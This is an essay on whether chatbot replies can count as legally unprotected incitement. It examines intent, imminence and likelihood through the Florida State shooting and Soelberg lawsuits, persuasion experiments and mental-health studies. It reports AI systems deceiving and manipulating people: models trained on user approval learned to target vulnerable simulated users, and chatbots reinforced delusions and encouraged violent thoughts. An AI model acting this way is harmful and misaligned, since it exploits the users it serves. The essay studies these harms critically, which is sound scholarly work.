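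Experiments suggest that training a language model on user approval can teach it to manipulate susceptible users, which is worse than flattering everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to earn good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. One model encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his week at work. When only 2 percent of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

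These experiments show that training can produce a pattern of behavior from which a jury would readily infer intent if a person were responsible. A salesman who lies only to customers with dementia, for example, plainly knows what he is doing. In the experiments, however, nobody had planned who the victims would be, and the researchers had rewarded only approval. The users were simulated, so the results do not show how often a commercial chatbot would behave like this with real people.

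This is probably the best case for Gervais and Nay's view that the law should sometimes treat AI conduct as intentional, but it still doesn't show the intent that incitement requires. If the trained model had any goal, it was a good rating, and harm to the user was at most a means of getting one. The same would be true of a model that encourages an attack because the user likes encouragement. The plaintiff could prove that the model systematically manipulated people without proving that its purpose was lawless action. Fraud or unfair trade practice law may suit such conduct better, since a seller who manipulates customers usually wants their money and doesn't care what else happens to them.

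### Judging conduct by an objective standard

For AI, Ayres and Balkin would replace the search for a guilty mind with two methods the law already uses for defendants whose thoughts are hidden or who have none. One ascribes an intention to the defendant, and the other measures the defendant's conduct against that of a reasonable person. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, the people who design, maintain and use AI programs would have to meet a standard of reasonable care instead.

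They argue that subjective standards protect human liberty, and that an AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself for fear of prosecution. Henderson and colleagues take a similar position on defamation. They would abolish the state-of-mind requirements for AI output and hold a company liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing the risk of false statements. Companies that followed the agreed practices would have a guarantee against liability, known as a safe harbor.

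Neither pair of proposals deals with incitement directly. Ayres and Balkin develop theirs for defamation and copyright, and Henderson and colleagues limit theirs to defamation. Extending them to incitement raises at least two problems. One is that developers, like the booksellers in *Smith*, can fear lawsuits even though models cannot. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge this when they warn that broad liability for falsehoods might lead companies to build chatbots that say only nice things about people or refuse to discuss them at all.

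Ayres and Balkin anticipate an objection based on the rights of listeners. They reply that the standard of protection is generally the same whether a court considers speakers or listeners. For example, a speaker who knowingly defames a public figure is liable even if an audience would have liked to hear the lie. But in that example the plaintiff has already proved the required state of mind, so it shows only that listeners' rights add no protection beyond the speaker's, not that a court may remove existing protection when the speaker is a machine. If the standard is the same from either point of view, listeners could claim the benefit of the intent requirement too.

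The other problem is that a presumption about foreseeable consequences would remove most of what distinguishes incitement from negligence. It would cover a chatbot that agrees with a delusion or answers a factual question, if somebody could have foreseen the result. Ayres and Balkin cite a much narrower authority for presumed intent. It is a comment in the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, and it treats people as having desired a result only if they knew it was certain or substantially certain to follow.

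Contract law, another of their examples, offers a better model for incitement. It takes a party's intention to be whatever a reasonable person would understand from the party's words and behavior, even if the party privately meant something else. A court could likewise ask whether a reasonable person in the user's position would have understood a chatbot's reply as urging him to commit the act at once. "Go in now" would meet this test, but agreement with a delusion or an account of past political violence usually would not, however foreseeable the harm. The court would separately consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care to prevent such replies, so that a company would not have to pay for every failure of an imperfect technology.

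Lower courts could not adopt this as the Brandenburg test outright, because the Supreme Court has said that the speaker's intent matters. They would have to hold that the intent requirement exists to protect human speakers and does not apply when no human is speaking. A developer that claimed the chatbot's reply as its own speech could still insist on proof of the developer's purpose.

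## Imminence in conversations that last for months

The Brandenburg test removes protection only from advocacy of *imminent* lawless action, and Gregory Hess won his case partly because he spoke of acting "later." A chatbot reply like "go in now" is easy to classify because it urges immediate action, but few of the conversations behind the current lawsuits seem to contain such a line. Those conversations went on for months, and the plaintiffs complain mainly about what the chatbot did to a user over the whole period. Whether the test can ever cover such conversations depends on why courts require imminence.

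### What the requirement is for

The best-known explanation of the imminence requirement comes from Justice Brandeis's separate opinion in *Whitney v. California* (1927). Charlotte Anita Whitney helped to organize the Communist Labor Party of California in 1919, and a jury convicted her under a state law against groups that advocated violent political change. The Supreme Court affirmed the conviction. Brandeis, joined by Justice Holmes, voted to affirm because Whitney had not argued at trial that her conduct posed no clear and present danger, but he rejected the majority's reasoning. He wrote that a state may not suppress speech out of fear unless the harm could arrive before there is an opportunity for full discussion. Where there is time to expose a falsehood by discussing it, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." The Court overruled the majority's decision in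 1969, and the word "imminent" in the Brandenburg test owes much to Brandeis's opinion.

Brandeis's opinion also suggests two reasons for requiring imminence that apply even if no one answers the speaker. He valued deliberation, and delay gives listeners time to think for themselves. Someone who hears a call to violence in March and acts on it in May has had two months to reject it, so it seems fairer to hold him responsible than to hold the speaker responsible. Delay also makes harm harder to predict. If officials could punish speech for harm it might cause next year, they could punish almost any radical, as California had punished Whitney.

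### A conversation that nobody else can answer

Whitney's party adopted its program at a public convention, so opponents could read it and argue against it, which nobody can do with a private chat. Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT over about thirteen months, according to a Florida Phoenix report that Orlando Weekly republished. OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the shooting. Thirteen months was enough time for other people to answer what ChatGPT was telling him, but only if they knew about it.

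Privacy alone is a weak reason to drop the imminence requirement, because letters and telephone calls are private too, and the Supreme Court has never made an exception for them. A relative, a doctor or a website may still contradict what the chatbot wrote, even without access to the chat. Some of the opposing speech may even come from the chatbot. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by the widow of one of the Florida victims, acknowledges that ChatGPT advised Ikner to see a therapist and twice directed him to a suicide hotline.

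The way a chatbot adapts to its user is a better reason for doubt. If a man's sister points out a flaw in a pamphlet he admires, he can't get a rebuttal from the pamphlet, but he can type her objection into a chatbot and get one within seconds. A sycophantic model will tend to favor the view he already holds. In a lawsuit over a killing in Connecticut, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT confirmed a man's belief that his family and friends were trying to kill him. Someone who believes this will not listen to the people best placed to correct him. Human manipulators also turn their followers against their families, but few are available at all hours.

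Time may also weaken the chatbot's own corrections. *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by a bystander injured in the Florida shooting, quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company explained that ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but might give an answer that violates its rules after many messages. More time in a conversation like this could therefore make correction less likely, whereas Brandeis assumed it would give the truth more chances.

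Delay does not protect a chatbot's user as Brandeis expected it to protect the public. The other reasons for requiring imminence apply better to chatbots. Most adults who talk with a chatbot for months can still think about what it tells them, although someone in a psychotic state may not be able to. It is also still very hard to predict which of many angry or lonely users will hurt somebody.

A developer can train the model to challenge a user who is drifting toward violence, which puts "more speech" into the private conversation itself. Nobody had that option with Whitney's party. If the developer had months to do this and failed, that is a good argument that it was careless but a poor one that the chatbot incited anyone.

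### Imminence as a matter of cause

In *Digitizing Brandenburg*, Green (2019) proposes keeping the imminence requirement but redefining it. Courts usually take imminence to mean closeness in time and place. Green, who had the internet in mind, would instead look at the links in the causal chain between the words and the crime, and at how ready the crime is to happen, which Green calls "ready-to-take-place-ness." The Latin root of "imminence" has to do with overhanging, and a rock that overhangs a road will fall eventually, though no one knows when.

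Accident law already uses "imminent" in something like this sense. Green cites *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the driver. A car with a defective wheel may run for months before anyone gets hurt, but Judge Cardozo wrote that the manufacturer had a duty to be vigilant if danger was reasonably certain, whether one called the danger inherent or imminent.

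Green argues that courts in speech cases are moving the same way. A Montana trial court held in 1995 that immediacy "cannot be the entire test" and that imminent harm means a highly predictable result. In *People v. Rubin* (1979), a California court found imminence when a speaker offered a reward for killing or injuring American Nazis at an event five weeks away. Green also relies on the *Hit Man* case, but it supports the theory less well because the Fourth Circuit held that the imminence requirement does not apply to helping a murderer. The reward offer in *Rubin* looks like solicitation, which does not require imminence either. Some of the change Green describes may therefore come from courts choosing a different category of unprotected speech.

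The causal reading fits a chatbot better than it fits a social media post. A post reaches thousands of strangers, any of whom might pass it on, whereas a chatbot's reply goes to one reader and the log records how he responds. Suppose a user types that he has bought a rifle and will attack his old office in three weeks, and the chatbot urges him to carry out the attack. A court that judged imminence by the number of days might protect the reply because the attack is three weeks away. Under Green's approach, the court could find the attack imminent because the user has a weapon, a target and a date, and lacks only the resolve that the reply encourages.

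The main danger of this approach is hindsight. After a killing, almost everything the killer read can look like a cause. In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a socialist's conviction for publishing a manifesto, comparing revolutionary speech to a spark that may smolder before it becomes a great fire. That theory of causation also had no time limit, and the Court used it to punish a manifesto that had caused no uprising. Green's standard is much stricter because it requires a crime that is ready to happen, but jurors would apply it knowing that the crime had happened.

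*Hess* is another problem for the causal reading, which Green believes gives results consistent with the landmark cases. A crowd that the police have just pushed off a street is presumably quite ready to take it back, so a judge who looked at readiness instead of the word "later" could easily have upheld Hess's conviction. Green also mentions another possible explanation for many of the decisions, that judges have been sympathetic to white supremacists and uncomfortable with the left. If that is true, it is a reason to be wary of a more flexible test, which would give judges' sympathies more room to affect the result.

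The causal reading could also expose much lawful speech to liability. VanLandingham (2019) points out in *Words We Fear* that the First Amendment protects much of the speech that draws people toward terrorism, including speech that glorifies violence, but not speech that directs an attack. She cites a survey of government-sponsored research in which the internet played some part in just under half of radicalization cases. The survey also found that the path to violence varied with the ideology, the period and the person. On such evidence, a jury would often have to guess which words had mattered. A developer worried about liability based on such guesses might stop its model from discussing the Oklahoma City bombing with anyone, including historians.

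Some writers go further than Green and would drop the imminence requirement in suits for damages. Green quotes Tiffany Komasara, who argued in 2002 that the requirement exists to justify restraining speech before violence breaks out, so it has no purpose once the violence has happened. Her argument would help every plaintiff in a chatbot case, and it has some force because a court looking back does not have to predict whether anyone will be hurt. But *Claiborne Hardware* was also a suit for damages over past violence, and the Supreme Court still took into account the weeks between Charles Evers's speech and the violence. The prospect of paying damages can also deter people from speaking, as the Court had recognized in *Sullivan*.

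Green's proposal would change only one element of the test. The plaintiff would still have to show that the chatbot's words urged a crime and that somebody had the required intent.

### The shooting at Florida State University

Shortly before noon on April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales at the university in Tallahassee and wounded several other people. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that Ikner, then a twenty-year-old student at the university, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, and that prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty. A court had scheduled his trial for October 2026.

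Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court on May 10, 2026. Elizabeth Mall, the injured bystander, sued on July 14, and Madison Askins filed a parallel complaint, *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the same day. Another survivor, Reese Gourley, sued in August, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

OpenAI disputes allegations in the complaints. The chat logs are firmer evidence because the state attorney's office released them to reporters. Many of the older messages are about homework, haircuts and dating. Nearly a year before the shooting, Ikner asked, what if Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber, "was right"? The messages from the last morning matter most for imminence. The table combines the Florida Phoenix's account with WBBJ's local television report, *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's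 attorneys claim*.

| Time before the shooting | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| About two and a half hours (9:27 a.m.) | Ikner asks how many victims it takes to get media coverage. ChatGPT describes three or more deaths as often the unofficial threshold. |
| About a minute later | He asks about three or more victims at his own university. ChatGPT replies that national coverage would be almost certain. |
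| About two hours | He asks how the country would react to a shooting there. ChatGPT describes a lockdown, heavy news coverage and condolences from the president. |
| A few hours at most | He asks when the student union is busiest. ChatGPT gives weekday lunchtimes, from 11:30 a.m. to 1:30 p.m. |
| About three minutes (11:54 a.m.) | He asks how to take the safety off a shotgun. ChatGPT explains, and offers to adapt its answer if he has a different model. |

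The reply about the shotgun came closer to the violence than anything Brandenburg, Hess or Evers said, and no third party could have countered it in three minutes. It still doesn't satisfy the imminence rule, which requires advocacy of imminent lawless action, because it gives an instruction without advocating anything. A plaintiff would do better to treat it as aid to a crime, for which imminence generally doesn't matter.

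The short gap is also poor evidence that ChatGPT persuaded Ikner to act. He chose when to ask, and someone who asks how to unlock a weapon minutes before an attack has probably already decided to attack. Causation is also harder to show because, according to Joshi's complaint, the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner went back to his car for a handgun, though the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had explained how to use the handgun too. The complaint also places his last question slightly later than the log does, after he had parked beside the student union at about 11:57.

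None of the other replies in the table comes closer to incitement. The answer about lunchtimes referred to a period that began within hours, but it described when students eat and did not suggest doing anything to them. The answers about news coverage are more disturbing because they could have given a man who wanted attention a number to aim for, but they left the decision whether to kill anyone entirely to him.

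OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual responses that anyone could find in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity." The replies quoted so far support the company's claim about encouragement. Joshi alleges more than those replies show, including that ChatGPT inflamed Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that change can require violence. But her complaint's account of the conversations does not quote a reply that argues for violence. Even if the log contains one, *Brandenburg* protects abstract teaching of this kind, including a general argument that violence can be necessary.

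In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, a column for the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2026) defends the replies as neutral answers to questions that many people ask for harmless reasons. Brown adds that Ikner may have spread his questions over separate sessions, which would make them hard to connect. That is a reasonable point about the year before the shooting, but not about the last morning, when he asked about victims, crowds and guns within a few hours. One reply from that morning was also less neutral than Brown suggests. After warning Ikner that a certain cartridge would be dangerous in a shotgun, ChatGPT asked what he planned to use it for and offered to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition. The reply reads like a shop assistant's offer, which could count against a company that should have been paying attention, but it is not a call to violence.

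Joshi answers such points by arguing that the conversations must be judged together. Her complaint uses the word "cumulatively" several times, and alleges that the whole exchange would have led "any thinking human" to see that Ikner was planning imminent harm. This argument is mostly about what *Ikner* wrote. A user's messages, taken together, may show what a developer should have noticed, which matters for negligence. To prove incitement, the plaintiff has to find a call to act in the chatbot's messages, taken together. Factual answers do not become advocacy just because there are many of them. Earlier messages can make a later answer look more like help with a crime, as when an explanation of a shotgun's safety follows a discussion of how many victims make the news, but they do not make it look more like encouragement to commit one.

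Joshi's own claims do not require her to prove incitement. Brown lists them as negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. OpenAI moved to dismiss in September 2026, arguing that it had no way of knowing Ikner's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). As of early December, no ruling on the motion had been reported. If the judge decides that the First Amendment protects these replies unless they are incitement, Joshi will have great difficulty because they contain no urging, rather than because of their timing.

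### Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother

In the Connecticut case, the alleged harm built up much more gradually. On August 5, 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich. According to the complaints summarized in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking with ChatGPT, which was then running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoia by agreeing with him, and that its memory of earlier conversations made this worse.

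In December 2025, the executor of Soelberg's mother's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, in a case that centers on the killing. About three weeks later, on December 29, Emily Lyons, on behalf of Soelberg's own estate, filed a federal suit that centers on the suicide.

The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the federal complaint as saying that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. Later, it allegedly told him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. The state suit says ChatGPT convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose." No court has found that ChatGPT wrote any of this or that it caused the deaths.

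Even if all the allegations are true, none of the reported messages satisfies the imminence rule. They confirm Soelberg's false beliefs but do not tell him to attack anyone, at any time. The statement that his mother had tried to kill him comes closest, because a man who believes that may conclude he has to defend himself.

In John Stuart Mill's example of the corn dealer, the speaker outside the dealer's house also makes an assertion without ordering anyone to act, yet Mill thought he could deserve punishment because of where and when he says it. By the same reasoning, if Soelberg had just typed that he was standing outside his mother's door with a weapon, a message that she was about to kill him might amount to incitement. The same message on an ordinary afternoon weeks earlier would be much harder to call incitement. The reported allegations don't include what he had told ChatGPT at the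 time or how long before the killing the message came.

Lyons would face an additional problem if a court took "lawless action" literally, because her suit concerns the suicide and not the killing.

The lack of a single message that is enough by itself might not matter if a court could treat months of messages as one long utterance. The *Brandenburg* opinion's phrase about "steeling" a group to violent action gives this some support, since steeling people usually takes time. But the phrase comes from *Noto v. United States* (1961), in which the Court reversed a Communist official's conviction because the evidence of the party's teaching did not show a sufficiently strong and widespread call to violence. Repetition helped the government only as evidence that somebody had made such a call. The trial judge in Michelle Carter's case also divided up a long exchange, convicting her for its last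 moments and not for the two weeks of pressure before them.

Treating the conversation as one utterance would also make the imminence requirement nearly meaningless. The court would presumably measure the delay from the end of the utterance, which is the user's last session. People who rely on a chatbot use it almost every day, so the last session will nearly always be close to whatever they do next. Ikner asked ChatGPT about everyday matters almost daily. Even if he had asked about nothing else in his final week, the shooting would still have come within hours of the conversation's end.

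A more workable approach is to use the history to interpret a particular message. Suppose a chatbot had told Soelberg for months that his mother was an assassin, and then told him to "end the threat tonight." That instruction would be vague by itself, but after those months it would plainly be a call to kill her, and "tonight" would satisfy the imminence requirement. Courts already read a speaker's words in context, so this approach needs no new doctrine. It would also fit the last exchange between a chatbot and Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, whom it allegedly asked to "come home" moments before his death. It would add little in the Florida case, because the history there makes the replies look like assistance.

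Green's reading might be more helpful to the plaintiffs in the Connecticut case. If ChatGPT had convinced Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him, violence could have been overhanging, in Green's sense, for weeks before August 5. Soelberg was the only reader, and no third person had to pass the message on. But a court would have to find that the killing was ready to happen when the chatbot generated a particular message, and many people with paranoid beliefs never attack anyone. The court would also have to treat agreement with a delusion as advocacy, which Green's theory of imminence does not by itself allow.

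In March 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the federal suit, arguing that it largely duplicated the state case, according to the docket summary in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. On April 13, in the only reported ruling in the federal case, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it. He reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's. He did not decide whether either claim is sound or whether the First Amendment applies. Both suits rest on negligence and strict product liability, so the plaintiffs can argue that months of agreement were themselves the defect, without having to find one message that told Soelberg to act.

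## How likely chatbots are to persuade people into harmful acts

The Brandenburg test protects even a call for immediate violence unless it is likely to produce that violence. The Supreme Court has never put a number on "likely." Judges usually infer likelihood from the circumstances, such as the mood of a crowd, because nobody can repeat a speech to see how often a riot follows. Chatbots are easier to study because researchers can test the same model on thousands of people, compare them with people who had a different conversation, and count how many changed their minds or took the action the chatbot's messages encouraged.

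### Changing political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom chatted about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points more than a control condition with no persuasive conversation. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

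The researchers also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more persuasive for GPT-4.5. This supports treating a chatbot differently from the songs and films in the older cases.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes similar experiments around real votes, including national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might not carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).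 The effect could be stronger or weaker on a chatbot user in distress, who is not expecting an argument and may be less guarded.

Experiments have produced different results on how much personal information helps a model persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and Gallotti (2025) report on 900 people who debated either a human or GPT-4. Some of the opponents had demographic information about the person they were debating. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 percent of the time, which does not mean that it persuaded 64.4 percent of people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models personal information increased their persuasiveness by less than half a point on average. Neither study tested the kind of knowledge a companion chatbot collects, such as which fear has so far kept a user from acting.

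In 2026, a team with several of the same members tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers.

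The models' advantage over the debaters, who had by then had extra coaching, disappeared when the researchers made a model write messages as short and as slow as a debater's. The models normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but the slowed-down version made about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Explaining the advantage by the number of claims fits a chatbot that gives a user many reasons to believe their mother is a spy, but it fits poorly with a reply like "go in now", which contains no claims.

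The team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about political issues. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation is therefore a poor explanation for what a person does many months later. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day doesn't go months between conversations, and these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of such frequent use.

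### From opinions to acts

A person can move 12 points toward the view that political violence is sometimes justified and still have no inclination to hurt anyone. An average shift of 12 points could also mean either that everyone moved by 12 points or that a few people moved a lot and the rest didn't move. A court deciding an incitement case would care mostly about the people who moved a lot.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people acted when AI models asked them to. The models asked participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second.

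The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the conversation changed people's opinions and how much it increased signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Getting people to plan when and how they would act produced more signatures, as did leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Combining all the techniques worked best, raising signatures by 23.7 points.

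The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but they prompted action mainly among people who did. This suggests that encouragement may be more dangerous than persuasion. A chatbot is probably more likely to get a man who already wants to attack his old office to do it than to turn a peaceful man into an attacker. Causation is also harder to prove when the man already wanted to attack, because he might have done so anyway.

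Signing a petition takes a minute and risks nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that the acts they measured required relatively little of people. The donations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders required a little more, since participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Nobody knows how much a persuasive effect shrinks when the act is killing someone, which means overcoming fear, conscience and the prospect of prison. Researchers cannot ethically find out by trying to talk people into violence or suicide.

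### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Researchers can safely test how a chatbot replies in such a conversation by writing the user's messages themselves. Elaine Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements suggesting psychosis, such as expressions of suspicion or grandiosity, and 79 neutral statements of similar length. Two clinicians rated the replies. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the free version's odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones. A paid version, GPT-5 Auto, did better, but its replies were still much worse for the psychotic statements than for the neutral ones. OpenAI has since released newer models.

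Chatbots seem to handle suicidal thoughts better than other crises. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of them, up from 77 percent for the previous version. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the score rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the conversations, and the clinicians who advised it agreed with one another about a reply only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But Common Sense Media (2025), which assesses technology for families, also found that replies to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly, while chatbots kept missing signs of conditions such as mania and psychosis.

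Many of the remaining failures are omissions. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports on an earlier test in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers. General-purpose chatbots gave no suitable referral in about a quarter of the conversations, and companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse. These tests reveal little about incitement, because failing to refer someone to help isn't advocacy.

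Chatbots have encouraged self-harm and violent thoughts in real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose logs showed delusional thinking and who believed, or whose families believed, that they had suffered psychological harm. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

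The researchers recruited people who had been harmed, many of them through a support group, and excluded chat logs that showed no signs of delusion. The one-third figure therefore applies to conversations that had already gone badly, and doesn't show how common such conversations are. An AI model also did most of the labeling, although its labels matched the researchers' about as well as the researchers' labels matched one another. Even so, the logs show that chatbots have encouraged violent thoughts in real use, not only when researchers tried to make them do so.

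In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some of the team worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a story of persecution. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The team mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what users did next. But they found that some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and then acted on them. Users also gave a thumbs-up to potentially distorting conversations more often than to others, another sign of the risk in training models on user approval.

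Chatbots also help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used an AI chatbot had significantly fewer symptoms than those on a waiting list. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that research on benefits typically covers mental health chatbots with guardrails or clinical oversight, whereas people in the reported cases of severe harm were mostly using general-purpose chatbots on their own. The benefits could still be large for someone with nobody else to talk to at night. They matter for deciding what developers should have to do, but they don't reduce the chance that a message urging a user to die will persuade that user.

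### Patients and heavy users

Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. They found 73, according to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, and judged that AI had contributed to the psychosis of 28. Another 28 had delusions about AI, but their records didn't show that they had talked to a chatbot. Among the 28 whose psychosis involved chatbot use, about 61 percent were having their first psychotic episode, and AI had most often amplified an existing problem.

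Most of these cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, an especially sycophantic model, in May 2024. The timing suggests the model may have contributed, but over the same period more people were using chatbots and more doctors had learned to ask about them. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 of them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, told Neuroscience News that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in recorded cases, but that many more have probably gone undetected.

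Reports on individual patients give more detail, and often another possible cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a thirteen-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she developed delusions of grandeur. But when she arrived at the hospital, she also had a low fever and had not slept at all for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but whose episode began with drugs or another substance. One review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that such evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

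Tort law requires less proof of causation than medical researchers do. Psychosis often begins when a trigger, such as a drug or a breakup, affects a person with an underlying vulnerability, according to the chair of the University of Michigan's psychiatry department in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. A defendant can be liable for causing an injury that also had other causes, so a family has to show that the chatbot's replies were among the causes in its case, but not that a healthy person would have reacted the same way.

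Research on heavy users has the same difficulty. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 works, 36 of them about emotional dependence on chatbots, and found that problematic use is associated with symptoms of poor mental health. Heavy use may worsen people's mental health, but people who are already lonely or ill may also use chatbots more. Moore and colleagues could not tell cause from effect either. In their logs, declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, but they say the declarations could either prolong a conversation or result from its length. A convincing test would randomly assign people to months of heavy use, which no researcher could ethically do with people at risk of psychosis or suicide.

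Some overlap between chatbot use and illness is bound to be coincidence. Michigan Medicine cites a survey in which 22 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21 used AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins around that age. Many young people would therefore have a first episode while using a chatbot even if chatbots had no effect. People in despair also have more reason than others to ask a chatbot about it.

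There is even less evidence on violence. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about thirty people facing violent felony charges in one year. Chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes, and both had come to hold messianic beliefs. But defendants who see a forensic psychiatrist are more likely than other defendants to have delusions, so two in thirty is not an estimate of how often chatbots contribute to violent crime.

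### A tiny share of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent may be too attached to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people and 0.07 percent is 560,000. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, the numbers would be about 1.35 million and 630,000.

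These are rough estimates. OpenAI says its detection system has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and some users appear in more than one group, so the groups cannot be added together. The figures also describe what users wrote, not how ChatGPT affected them. Many people think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, and any service with 900 million users will include many of these people.

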